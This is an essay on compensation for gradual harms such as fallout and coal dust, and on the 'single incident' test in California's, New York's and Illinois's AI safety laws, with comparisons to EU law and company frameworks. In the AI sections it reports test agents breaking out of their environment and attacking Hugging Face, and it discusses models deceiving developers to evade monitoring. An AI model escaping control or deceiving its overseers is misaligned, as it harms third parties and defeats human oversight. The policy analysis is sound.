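The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars a licensed plant from giving any member of the public a dose of more than 0.1 rem a year. A plant that gives a neighbour 0.11 rem in a year breaks the rule even if all its equipment worked as designed. At the limit, a neighbour would need 200 years to accumulate the 20 rem in the test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO).

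The limit applies to each person's dose and does not cap the total harm to a town. Suppose 20,000 people each receive 0.1 rem a year, for a collective dose of 2,000 person-rem. On the usual assumption, that causes about one fatal cancer a year, so after 60 years the plant would have killed about 60 people without ever exceeding the limit. Doses from real plants are far lower, because operators must also keep them as low as is reasonably achievable, and the design targets for reactors are a few thousandths of a rem a year. At 0.005 rem a year, the same town would have about one extra death every 20 years.

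The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers large factories, power stations, waste incinerators and intensive pig and poultry farms. Each site needs a permit, and officials base its emission limits largely on what the best available techniques can achieve at a reasonable cost, so some harm may remain.

Waste incinerators may emit at most 0.1 billionths of a gram of dioxin per cubic metre of gas. An incinerator that releases 200,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, all year, could emit about 0.18 grams of dioxin a year. At that rate, it would need roughly 170,000 years to emit the 30 kilograms that may have escaped at Seveso in an afternoon. But the limit applies to the concentration, so an operator who builds a second, identical furnace can lawfully double the emissions.

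EU legislators amended the directive in 2024 so that people whose health suffers can claim compensation from the company responsible if it broke the rules. Governments had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Even with strong evidence that the emissions had killed people, the 60 neighbours would benefit only if the factory had exceeded its permit.

### Radiation payments without proof of cause

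The United States exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. According to the Justice Department, workers exposed to radiation sued, but appeals courts dismissed their cases. In 1990 Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), which pays people without requiring them to prove what made them ill.

Congress replaced that proof with lists of places, dates and diseases. A "downwinder", someone who lived where fallout from the tests might have landed, must show three things:

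- They were in a listed area for at least a year between January 1951 and November 1962, or for the whole of July 1962.
- They later developed leukaemia or one of 18 other kinds of cancer.
- The cancer began long enough after their first exposure, which means at least two years for leukaemia and five for the others.

A woman who lived in Idaho from 1955 to 1957 and developed breast cancer in 1998 would receive $100,000. She wouldn't have to estimate her dose, show which test caused the cancer, or say whether the disease ran in her family. A sister with the same cancer who had left Idaho after eleven months would receive nothing.

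The U.S. *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) states that fallout "is presumed to have generated an excess of cancers" and apologises on behalf of the nation. This presumption is about a population, and nobody can tell which patients' cancers the fallout caused, so the government pays everyone who meets the conditions. Many recipients would probably have developed cancer anyway, because breast, colon and lung cancer are common everywhere.

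Uranium workers qualify under a similar test if they were employed for a year or exposed to a measured amount of radiation in the mine, and then developed a listed lung or kidney disease.

Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025. It raised payments to $100,000, from $50,000 for downwinders and $75,000 for people present at the tests, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). It also extended the programme to all of New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and to certain postcodes near sites with waste from the wartime bomb project, such as those around St Louis. Patients from those postcodes receive at least $50,000, or their survivors receive $25,000.

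The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) gives the results:

| Claims received | Approved | Denied | Pending | Paid or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 July 2025 | 42,599 | 14,480 | 2 | $2.74 billion |
| Under the 2025 law | 9,750 | 46 | 41,913 | $0.68 billion |

Officials approved about 75 percent of the older claims they decided and 99.5 percent of the newer ones. The newer rate will probably fall, since officials tend to approve the easiest claims first. If they approve all 22,517 pending downwinder claims, those claims alone will cost about $2.25 billion, nearly as much as the programme paid in its first 35 years.

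A complete RECA claim succeeds automatically if officials have not decided it within twelve months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Delay therefore favours the claimant, whereas in an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) case it favours the defendant.

The programme's authorisation ends on 31 December 2027, although cancers will continue to appear after that. In August 2026 members of the House introduced a bill to extend the programme for 15 years and cover more communities (Exchange Monitor, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*, 2026).

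### Black lung benefits

Coal miners can develop black lung disease after breathing coal dust for years. The disease caused or contributed to about 75,000 American deaths between 1970 and 2016, an average of about 1,600 a year, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). Congress created benefits for miners with the disease in 1969, the year after an explosion killed 78 men at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia. Black lung's average yearly toll was roughly twenty times that of the explosion, but it took the explosion and then a miners' strike over black lung to get the law passed.

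To receive US federal black lung benefits, a miner must show that he has the disease, that it arose at least partly from coal mining, that he is totally disabled, and that the disease contributed substantially to the disability. The law presumes some of these links for miners with long careers, though companies can present evidence against the presumption. The miner does not have to work out which mine's dust damaged his lungs. The company that employed him most recently usually pays, even if he spent most of his career elsewhere. If officials can't identify a liable company, or the company doesn't pay, a federal trust fund pays the benefits.

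In 2026 the benefit is $793.60 a month for a miner without dependants and $1,587.10 for one with three or more, according to the Labor Department's *Division of Coal Mine Workers' Compensation (DCMWC)*. Miners also receive medical cover for the disease. In fiscal 2025, about 22,500 people, including survivors and dependants, received $153 million, an average of about $6,800 each.

Black lung claims are much harder to win than radiation claims. Officials approved only about 11 percent of the nearly 53,000 miners' claims filed from 2013 and closed by August 2024. This is partly because miners must be totally disabled, whereas RECA claimants need only a listed cancer. A coal company that would have to pay a miner can also contest the claim, whereas the government pays downwinders and no opposing party is involved. Forty percent of the approved claims were appealed, usually by companies, and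 an appealed claim typically took more than three years to close. Those that reached a federal appeals court took about seven. Miners who receive payments during an appeal may have to return them if they lose.

The disability requirement is a severity threshold, but officials apply it to one person's accumulated damage. If they refuse a miner because he can still work, he may apply again when his lungs get worse, and 2,655 miners won their claims this way. FEMA has no equivalent for a state where three moderate storms together do as much damage as one large one.

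The same 1969 law limited dust in mines, but the disease persists, and cases of its most severe form have risen in recent years. One likely reason, according to GAO, is that miners now cut through more rock to reach thinner seams.

### Lawsuits over years of releases

From 1944 the Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons and released radioactive iodine. Cows ate contaminated grass, and people drank their milk. Scientists later estimated that 88 percent of the iodine releases had happened by 1946, but the public first learned of them in 1990. More than two thousand residents sued the companies that had run the plant, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008).

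The residents sued under the Price-Anderson Act, and the courts allowed the case to proceed as one about a "nuclear incident", although the releases had lasted for years. The companies argued that they had kept the iodine within levels the government had authorised. General Electric, which took over the plant in 1946, had asked to let the uranium cool for longer, which would have reduced emissions, but the government had refused. The appeal court held the companies strictly liable anyway, so the residents did not have to prove negligence.

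Owners of commercial reactors are in a stronger position because several other appeals courts have treated the federal dose limits as the standard of care. A neighbour who sues must therefore show that the plant exceeded those limits, so complying with them can protect the company from liability.

#### The problem of proving cause

The residents still had to prove that they would not have fallen ill "but for" the radiation. The two sides agreed to try the claims of twelve representative residents first, hoping the results would lead to a settlement. The judge dismissed six of these claims before trial. Scientific studies could link thyroid disease to doses of 100 rads or more, but none of the six remaining residents had received that much, and many had received less than 40. Two with thyroid cancer won $227,508 and $317,251. The other four lost, one of them after a second trial, though the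 appeal court found that errors about evidence had affected three of the verdicts.

An example shows why these cases are hard. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 would normally develop a disease, and a plant's releases raise this to 15. Each of the 15 patients has a one in three chance of having been harmed by the plant. If each must prove that the plant was more likely than not the cause, and has only the statistics as evidence, all 15 lose. If the releases had instead raised the number to 21, all 21 would win, including 10 who would have become ill anyway.

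A payment scheme like RECA would give $100,000 to each of the 15, for a total of $1.5 million, or $300,000 for each illness the plant caused. The lawsuit leaves the five victims with nothing, while the scheme pays them but also pays ten people the plant did not harm. Paying those ten seems easier to accept when the government caused the exposure, since the money helps a sick person even if the radiation didn't cause the illness. It's harder to justify when a private company has to pay.

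The Hanford judges partly recognised this problem in 2002, when they ruled that a resident could go to trial without showing that the radiation had doubled the risk. Evidence about the individual resident may still persuade a jury.

People who had been exposed but had no symptoms received no compensation. Three residents asked for the cost of medical monitoring, which might have found thyroid disease early, but the court ruled that the act does not cover monitoring without physical injury.

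#### Rocky Flats

Neighbours of the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado sued mainly over their land. In 1989 the FBI raided the plant and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years and some of it had reached nearby soil and groundwater. The case took 15 years to come to trial, according to Courthouse News. The neighbours won a judgment of about $926 million, including $549 million in interest for the delay.

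The companies, Dow Chemical and Rockwell, appealed, arguing that the jury might have found a "nuclear incident" without the injury, property damage or loss of use that the act requires. The appeal court agreed in 2010 and set the judgment aside. According to Justia's summary of *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015), the court called the companies' argument a "curious tactical decision" because the act's cap on liability also protects defendants.

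The neighbours then accepted that no incident had occurred and relied instead on Colorado's law of nuisance, which protects people's use and enjoyment of their land. The companies argued that the act barred such a claim, but in 2015 the appeal court rejected this too, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. The following year, 26 years after the neighbours sued, the companies agreed to pay $375 million.

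The ruling departed from every other federal appeals court that had considered the question, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims*. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the industry's liability cover, warned the Supreme Court that an exception for "lesser occurrences" could have perverse results. The warning has some merit, because a company whose pollution does too little damage to count as an incident could face state lawsuits without the liability cap that would protect it after a serious accident. But the other courts' approach can be at least as strange in its results. Neighbours with contaminated land may lose the federal claim because the damage is too slight, and the state claim because the federal act displaces it.

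### Insurance and gradual pollution

Until the 1960s, ordinary American liability policies covered injury or damage "caused by accident". Courts disagreed about whether that included gradual harm, such as damage from a tank that had leaked for eight months.

In 1966 insurers knowingly agreed to cover gradual harm. The insurance industry's standard liability policy replaced "accident" with "occurrence", which it defined to include harmful exposure to conditions over time, as long as the insured company had not expected or intended the damage. The policy covered harm that occurred while it was in force, even if the victim sued decades later.

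Insurers soon found pollution too expensive to cover, and from 1970 they excluded it unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". Companies and insurers then fought for two decades over whether "sudden" meant "unexpected" or "abrupt", and American courts divided over the question. A tank that leaked unnoticed for eight months would be covered under the first reading, but under the second the company would have to pay for the whole clean-up itself.

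New Jersey's highest court considered the pollution exclusion in liability insurance in 1993, in a case about mercury from a chemical plant. Insurers had told state regulators in 1970 that the new clause merely clarified existing cover, so the court ruled that it applied only when a company had intentionally discharged a known pollutant. The chemical company still lost, because the businesses it had taken over had knowingly discharged pollutants for years.

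In the mid-1980s American insurers removed the exception for sudden discharges from the pollution exclusion in their standard policy, so the policy excluded most pollution, whether sudden or gradual. After that, disputes over the exception mattered only for older policies. British insurers kept an exception from 1991, but only for an incident that takes place "in its entirety at a specific time and place". Companies can buy specialist pollution cover, which usually applies to claims they report while the policy is in force and normally excludes contamination they already know about.

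Insurers can reasonably refuse to cover a factory's daily emissions, because insurance is for losses that may or may not happen and the factory knows what leaves its chimney. A hidden leak is different, because the company could not have planned for it and its neighbours may need the insurer's money if the company goes bankrupt. The British policy wording excludes both. Insurers want a date to know which year's policy should pay, and a slow leak does not have one.

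### How long the remedies take

Most of these remedies arrived decades after the exposure began, whereas the insurers at Three Mile Island paid within days.

| People affected | Exposure began | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island evacuees | 1979 | Insurers' payments, 1979 | Days |
| Nevada test downwinders | 1951 | RECA, 1990 | 39 years |
| Uranium miners | 1942 | RECA, 1990 | 48 years |
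| Hanford neighbours | 1944 | First jury awards, 2005 | 61 years |
| Rocky Flats neighbours | 1952 | Settlement, 2016 | 64 years |
| New Mexico downwinders | 1945 | RECA, widened in 2025 | 80 years |

Some of the delay came from ignorance or secrecy. Nobody near Hanford could have sued in 1950 over releases the government had not disclosed. But doctors had described black lung in the early nineteenth century, so the wait until 1969 was mostly political. The latest extension of RECA also depended on politics. The Senate passed a wider version by 69 votes to 30 in March 2024, and the programme expired three months later because the House never voted on it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry*.

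The delay between exposure and illness makes old records essential. A downwinder may need to prove where she lived in 1955 and what a doctor diagnosed in 1975. Some claimants with the strongest cases will have died, and their families may have thrown away the records. In *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act and Cancer Registries*, Bateman and Rycroft urge colleagues who run cancer registries to confirm diagnoses for claimants or the Justice Department where state law allows.

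These remedies also work best when the cause can be identified from the disease itself. A doctor can readily identify coal dust as the cause of scars in a miner's lungs, but thyroid cancer looks much the same whether or not the patient drank contaminated milk. Where the disease is common, officials need to know what people were exposed to and roughly how much. The Hanford claims depended on a government project that reconstructed releases from as far back as 1944.

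Harm that never leads to a diagnosis is even harder for the law to handle. Suppose a pollutant lowers the test scores of every child in a city by two points. A regulator who knows about it can limit the emissions, but there is no disease to put on a list, and no parent could show that their child would otherwise have scored higher.

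## The single-incident test in AI safety laws and company frameworks

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if the harm would come from one incident. New York and Illinois have since copied this definition almost word for word. California's legislators built the law around an event, as earlier legislators had done for reactors and chemical plants. They tried to act before a disaster, whereas compensation for fallout and coal dust came decades after the exposure began.

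### How California defines catastrophic risk

The definition is one long sentence, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. It must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

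- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material", and they set no probability threshold. A company that sees a one in a million chance of 10,000 deaths has to decide whether that risk is material. "Materially contribute" is an easier test to meet than sole cause. If a terrorist relies on a model for the hardest step in making a pathogen and does everything else himself, the model has contributed to any resulting deaths.

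The casualty test requires at least 51 victims. Deaths and serious injuries probably count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and damage are counted separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither test, much as a chemical accident can narrowly miss several of the Seveso criteria.

The list of conduct is closed, and it excludes some very large accidents. Suppose a hospital group lets a model set drug doses, and one night a miscalculation kills 80 patients. That is enough deaths in one incident, but the risk of such an accident is probably not "catastrophic" in California, because the model made no weapon and did not escape anyone's control, and an honest miscalculation is not murder. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists chemical or biological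 weapons as a separate ground, alongside at least 50 deaths and theft or damage above $1 billion. But help with a weapon counts only if it could also cause harm on the required scale.

Read strictly, the words "arising from a single incident" could apply only to property damage, the harm named just before them. That reading would be odd, because the list of conduct is attached to the same words and would also apply only to property damage, so any 51 deaths to which a model contributed would count. The Assembly committee that examined the bill read the words as applying to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. The statute defines "property" as tangible or intangible, but does not define "incident" or "serious injury".

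Companies need not count risks from information already available in much the same form outside AI models, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property. If an attack costs a listed company $300 million in repairs and reduces its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

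### How the wording changed in 2025

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, used a looser test. An early version in 2024 counted cyberattack damage of $500 million or more from either a single incident or several related ones. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, after the group had reported, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

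The July text did not yet have the present definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed that text for a hearing on 16 July and a revised text for a hearing on 11 September.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial loss above $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to, or loss of, property, excluding share values |
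| Link between the harms | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |

Halving the number of people widened the definition, and every other change in the table narrowed it or left it about the same. Dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" may matter most for theft. Suppose someone sets a model to steal $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July text, that would plainly have been one scheme. Under the enacted text, a company could argue that it was 60,000 incidents, and the state would have to argue that the whole campaign was one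 incident. Insurers and their customers have disputed the same question for decades, although their contracts usually define the terms better.

The legislature left little explanation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the main changes, including the exclusion for share values and the narrower reporting duties. The list does not include the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct", unless a general entry about refining definitions covers it. The committee also did not explain why the threshold was now 50 people.

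Trade groups opposed the September text unless legislators amended it further. The parts of their letter that the committee printed discuss the size of the companies covered, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not the single-incident clause. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill as a whole to lobbying by the technology industry. The clause probably lost its extra words in the same round of concessions, but the public record doesn't show who asked for the cut or why.

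It is also possible that few people noticed the change. The committee met only about a week after the September amendments were printed, and one page of its analysis still used the July wording for the financial loss. In July, when the threshold still included schemes and courses of conduct, the committee had written approvingly that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured".

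### Reporting incidents that have already happened

Companies apply the definition of catastrophic risk in advance, when they write their safety frameworks and assess new models. A separate part of SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident" after it happens. There are four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains access to, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
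- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke the deception does not count.

A company must report stolen weights or loss of control if one person is injured as a result, even if the injury is minor. The single-incident clause does not affect these reports, but it does affect the reporting of catastrophes and deception, because both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Deception is the only kind of incident that a company must report when nobody has been harmed. CalMatters omits it from its summary of the reporting requirements.

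The July text was much broader. It covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any deception outside a test designed to elicit it, and any loss of control that caused financial damage. Under the enacted law, if a model escapes control and destroys $900 million of data without injuring anybody, the company has no clear duty to report it, because the damage is below $1 billion and the loss-of-control category does not cover financial loss.

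This gap became a political issue in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was physically hurt. If the attack cost Hugging Face money, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the July 2025 text. Under the enacted text, OpenAI might have to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and even then the parties could dispute whether the test had been designed to elicit that behaviour.

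On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, partly to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would widen incident reporting and give the state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Legislators would have to enact them, and the reported proposals do not change the single-incident clause in the definition of catastrophic risk.

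SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This review does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

#### Deadlines and secrecy

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

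Trade groups complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. The law partly addresses this by letting a company file an amended report later. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. The committee puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary with anonymous, combined information. It has apparently published nothing about any reports it received in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were, if any.

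The first summary may also be inconclusive. If it shows no incidents, the models may have been safe, the definition may have been too narrow, or companies may have failed to report. The Seveso database has the same weakness, although the EU publishes details of individual accidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finished its own. That version set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion of damage and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to adopt much of the Californian text and keep several of New York's provisions.

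New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, brings the single-incident clause into New York law. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same numerical thresholds, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as California's, and it lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states. Illinois goes further than those states by requiring that independent auditors check large developers' compliance.

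The states differ more in how quickly companies must report. The Illinois deadlines in this table come from the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before the Governor signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
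| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| First summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses a similar test. In those two states, a company therefore cannot delay reporting by waiting for its lawyers to reach a firm conclusion.

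If a company learns on the morning of 1 March that a loss of control has probably injured someone, it must report the incident by 4 March in New York and Illinois, and by about 16 March in California. Any company that operates in all three states will have its report ready by 4 March, so the shorter deadline may become the effective one everywhere.

New York's fines are also higher than California's for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first. They are still much lower than in the version the legislature passed in 2025, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers. The act also bars private lawsuits based on violations of it, so an injured person would have to rely on other law.

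None of this gives a reason for the single-incident clause beyond the one that applied in California. Three states now have the same test, but two of them adopted the wording from the first, which had barely explained it.

### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates what companies must report from what they must guard against. The reporting duty applies to events called "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

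"Systemic risk" covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of their foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects must be able to spread "at scale". The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss and doesn't require the harm to come from one event.

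The EU requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Assembly committee noted that European regulators may also consider other evidence, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, so a model's reach can bring it under the stricter rules.

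The wider definition is also vaguer. A company in Europe has to judge what counts as a significant impact on society, without a figure like California's threshold of more than 50 deaths. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for general-purpose models makes this easier by naming four risks that companies should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three closely resemble the conduct on California's list, which includes nothing comparable to manipulation.

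### Severity levels in company frameworks

Before any of these laws took effect, the main AI companies had published their own frameworks for dangerous capabilities. Most of these frameworks set levels based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and describe the size of the resulting harm only in general terms. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

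| Company and version | Level of harm | Must it come from one event? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Large-scale devastation, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No |
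| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, with no number | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | "Catastrophic" outcomes, with no number | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure | Not stated |

OpenAI's thresholds were far higher than California's, but its framework allowed harm from several events to count toward them. OpenAI fully tracked a category of risk only if, among other things, the harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This excluded harm that built up over years and could be remedied, however large it became.

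Google DeepMind and Meta both included risks that do not fit a single event. Google DeepMind set a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour over many conversations, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is an average, so it can include many small effects as well as a few large ones. One of Meta's outcomes was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. The model that steals $20,000 from each of 60,000 people fits Meta's description much more easily than California's.

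A company's own harm threshold does not exempt it from the state's. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and to review it at least once a year. An attack that killed 200 people would fall well below the threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but OpenAI would still have to plan for it under California law. The state's definition would not require OpenAI to plan for a slower harm that killed thousands, though it could choose to.

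## Whether the single-event test fits AI harms that have no discrete accident

California's legislators barely explained why harm from AI must come from a single incident to count as catastrophic, and New York and Illinois copied the wording. Whether the test suits AI depends on how AI causes harm. AI can harm large numbers of people in at least four ways, and only one resembles an explosion or a reactor accident.

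| Kind of harm | Example | What links the victims |
|---|---|---|
| One operation with many victims | In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face | One attack |
| Many unconnected misuses | Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of women from ordinary photographs | One capability of one model |
| Continuing exposure | Every week, some people in distress talk to ChatGPT about suicide | One product, used for months |
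| Slow social change | In 2025, economists at Stanford University reported that employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of other workers | Only the technology |

The classification of a case can change as people learn more about it. For example, thefts that look unconnected may turn out to be the work of one gang.

### One operation with many victims

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had one group of agents, a known target and a date. A worse attack of this kind would fit event-based law well. If agents shut down the computers of 100 hospitals in one night, patients would need beds elsewhere and insurers would face 100 claims, all at the same time, and investigators could probably trace the agents through the computers' records.

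Officials might struggle to say when such an attack ended, because a copy of an agent could survive on a machine nobody had checked. The NRC had a similar problem with later releases at Three Mile Island and chose an end date anyway.

California's legislators had this kind of harm in mind. Their findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

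### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

Several writers want to apply the liability rules for nuclear reactors to AI, and most of them have one very large accident in mind. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat, or what was damaged, such as a power grid. The developer alone would be liable for such an event, without proof of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

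Trout's proposal closely resembles the extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) because easier rules for victims apply only once an event qualifies. But it also covers near misses, whereas an ENO requires a substantial release of radiation. The Three Mile Island accident, in which part of the core melted, would have had a good chance of qualifying under Trout's wording. If it had, evacuees could have claimed their hotel bills and lost wages without proving negligence.

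Victims can collect more under the cap with compulsory insurance than under unlimited liability without it, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model causes a $300 billion loss. With unlimited liability and no insurance, victims collect at most $50 billion. With a cap of $200 billion and compulsory insurance up to the cap, they collect $200 billion. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

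Compulsory insurance also addresses over-optimism. The most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium due this year is harder to ignore than a disaster they don't expect.

It would be difficult to find an insurer for a $200 billion policy. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a $200 billion policy would be at least 4,000 times as large. Trout expects the government to help with losses that no insurer can bear, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop in the style of the Price-Anderson Act. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes something similar. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*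 (2025) instead proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they monitor one another. Reactor owners share the cost of a large accident in much the same way.

#### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout expects insurers to act almost as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialist engineers to inspect reactors, and because it has no competitors in liability cover, it loses nothing by sharing safety advice. When a utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, that body took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

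*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports part of this, finding that nuclear insurers seem to price each site's risk successfully. But they price only the risk they bear, and policy limits protect them from the worst accidents. LawAI quotes and disputes the view of Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them. The nuclear record is encouraging, but it comes from an industry with fewer than 100 large reactors in the United States, all easy to find and inspect, whereas an AI model can change every month and run on thousands of customers' computers.

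#### Objections to the nuclear model

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it compares, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, goes further and lists three difficulties:

- People may dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need.
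- Reactor operators are large and can bear the liability, but a company that builds on someone else's model may be a small start-up. Contributions to a harm are also hard to trace along the chain.
- Many AI harms, such as biased decisions or cultural erosion, are spread out and cumulative, with no single company behind them.

The dispute over definitions is the least serious of the three, since the NRC wrote its criteria years before it needed them. Trout partly solves the problem of small companies by making only the developers of the most advanced models liable, but a hospital that used a model carelessly would then pay nothing for the resulting deaths. Germany and Austria raised this kind of objection when governments drafted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, because a rule that makes the operator pay for everything frees other negligent people from liability.

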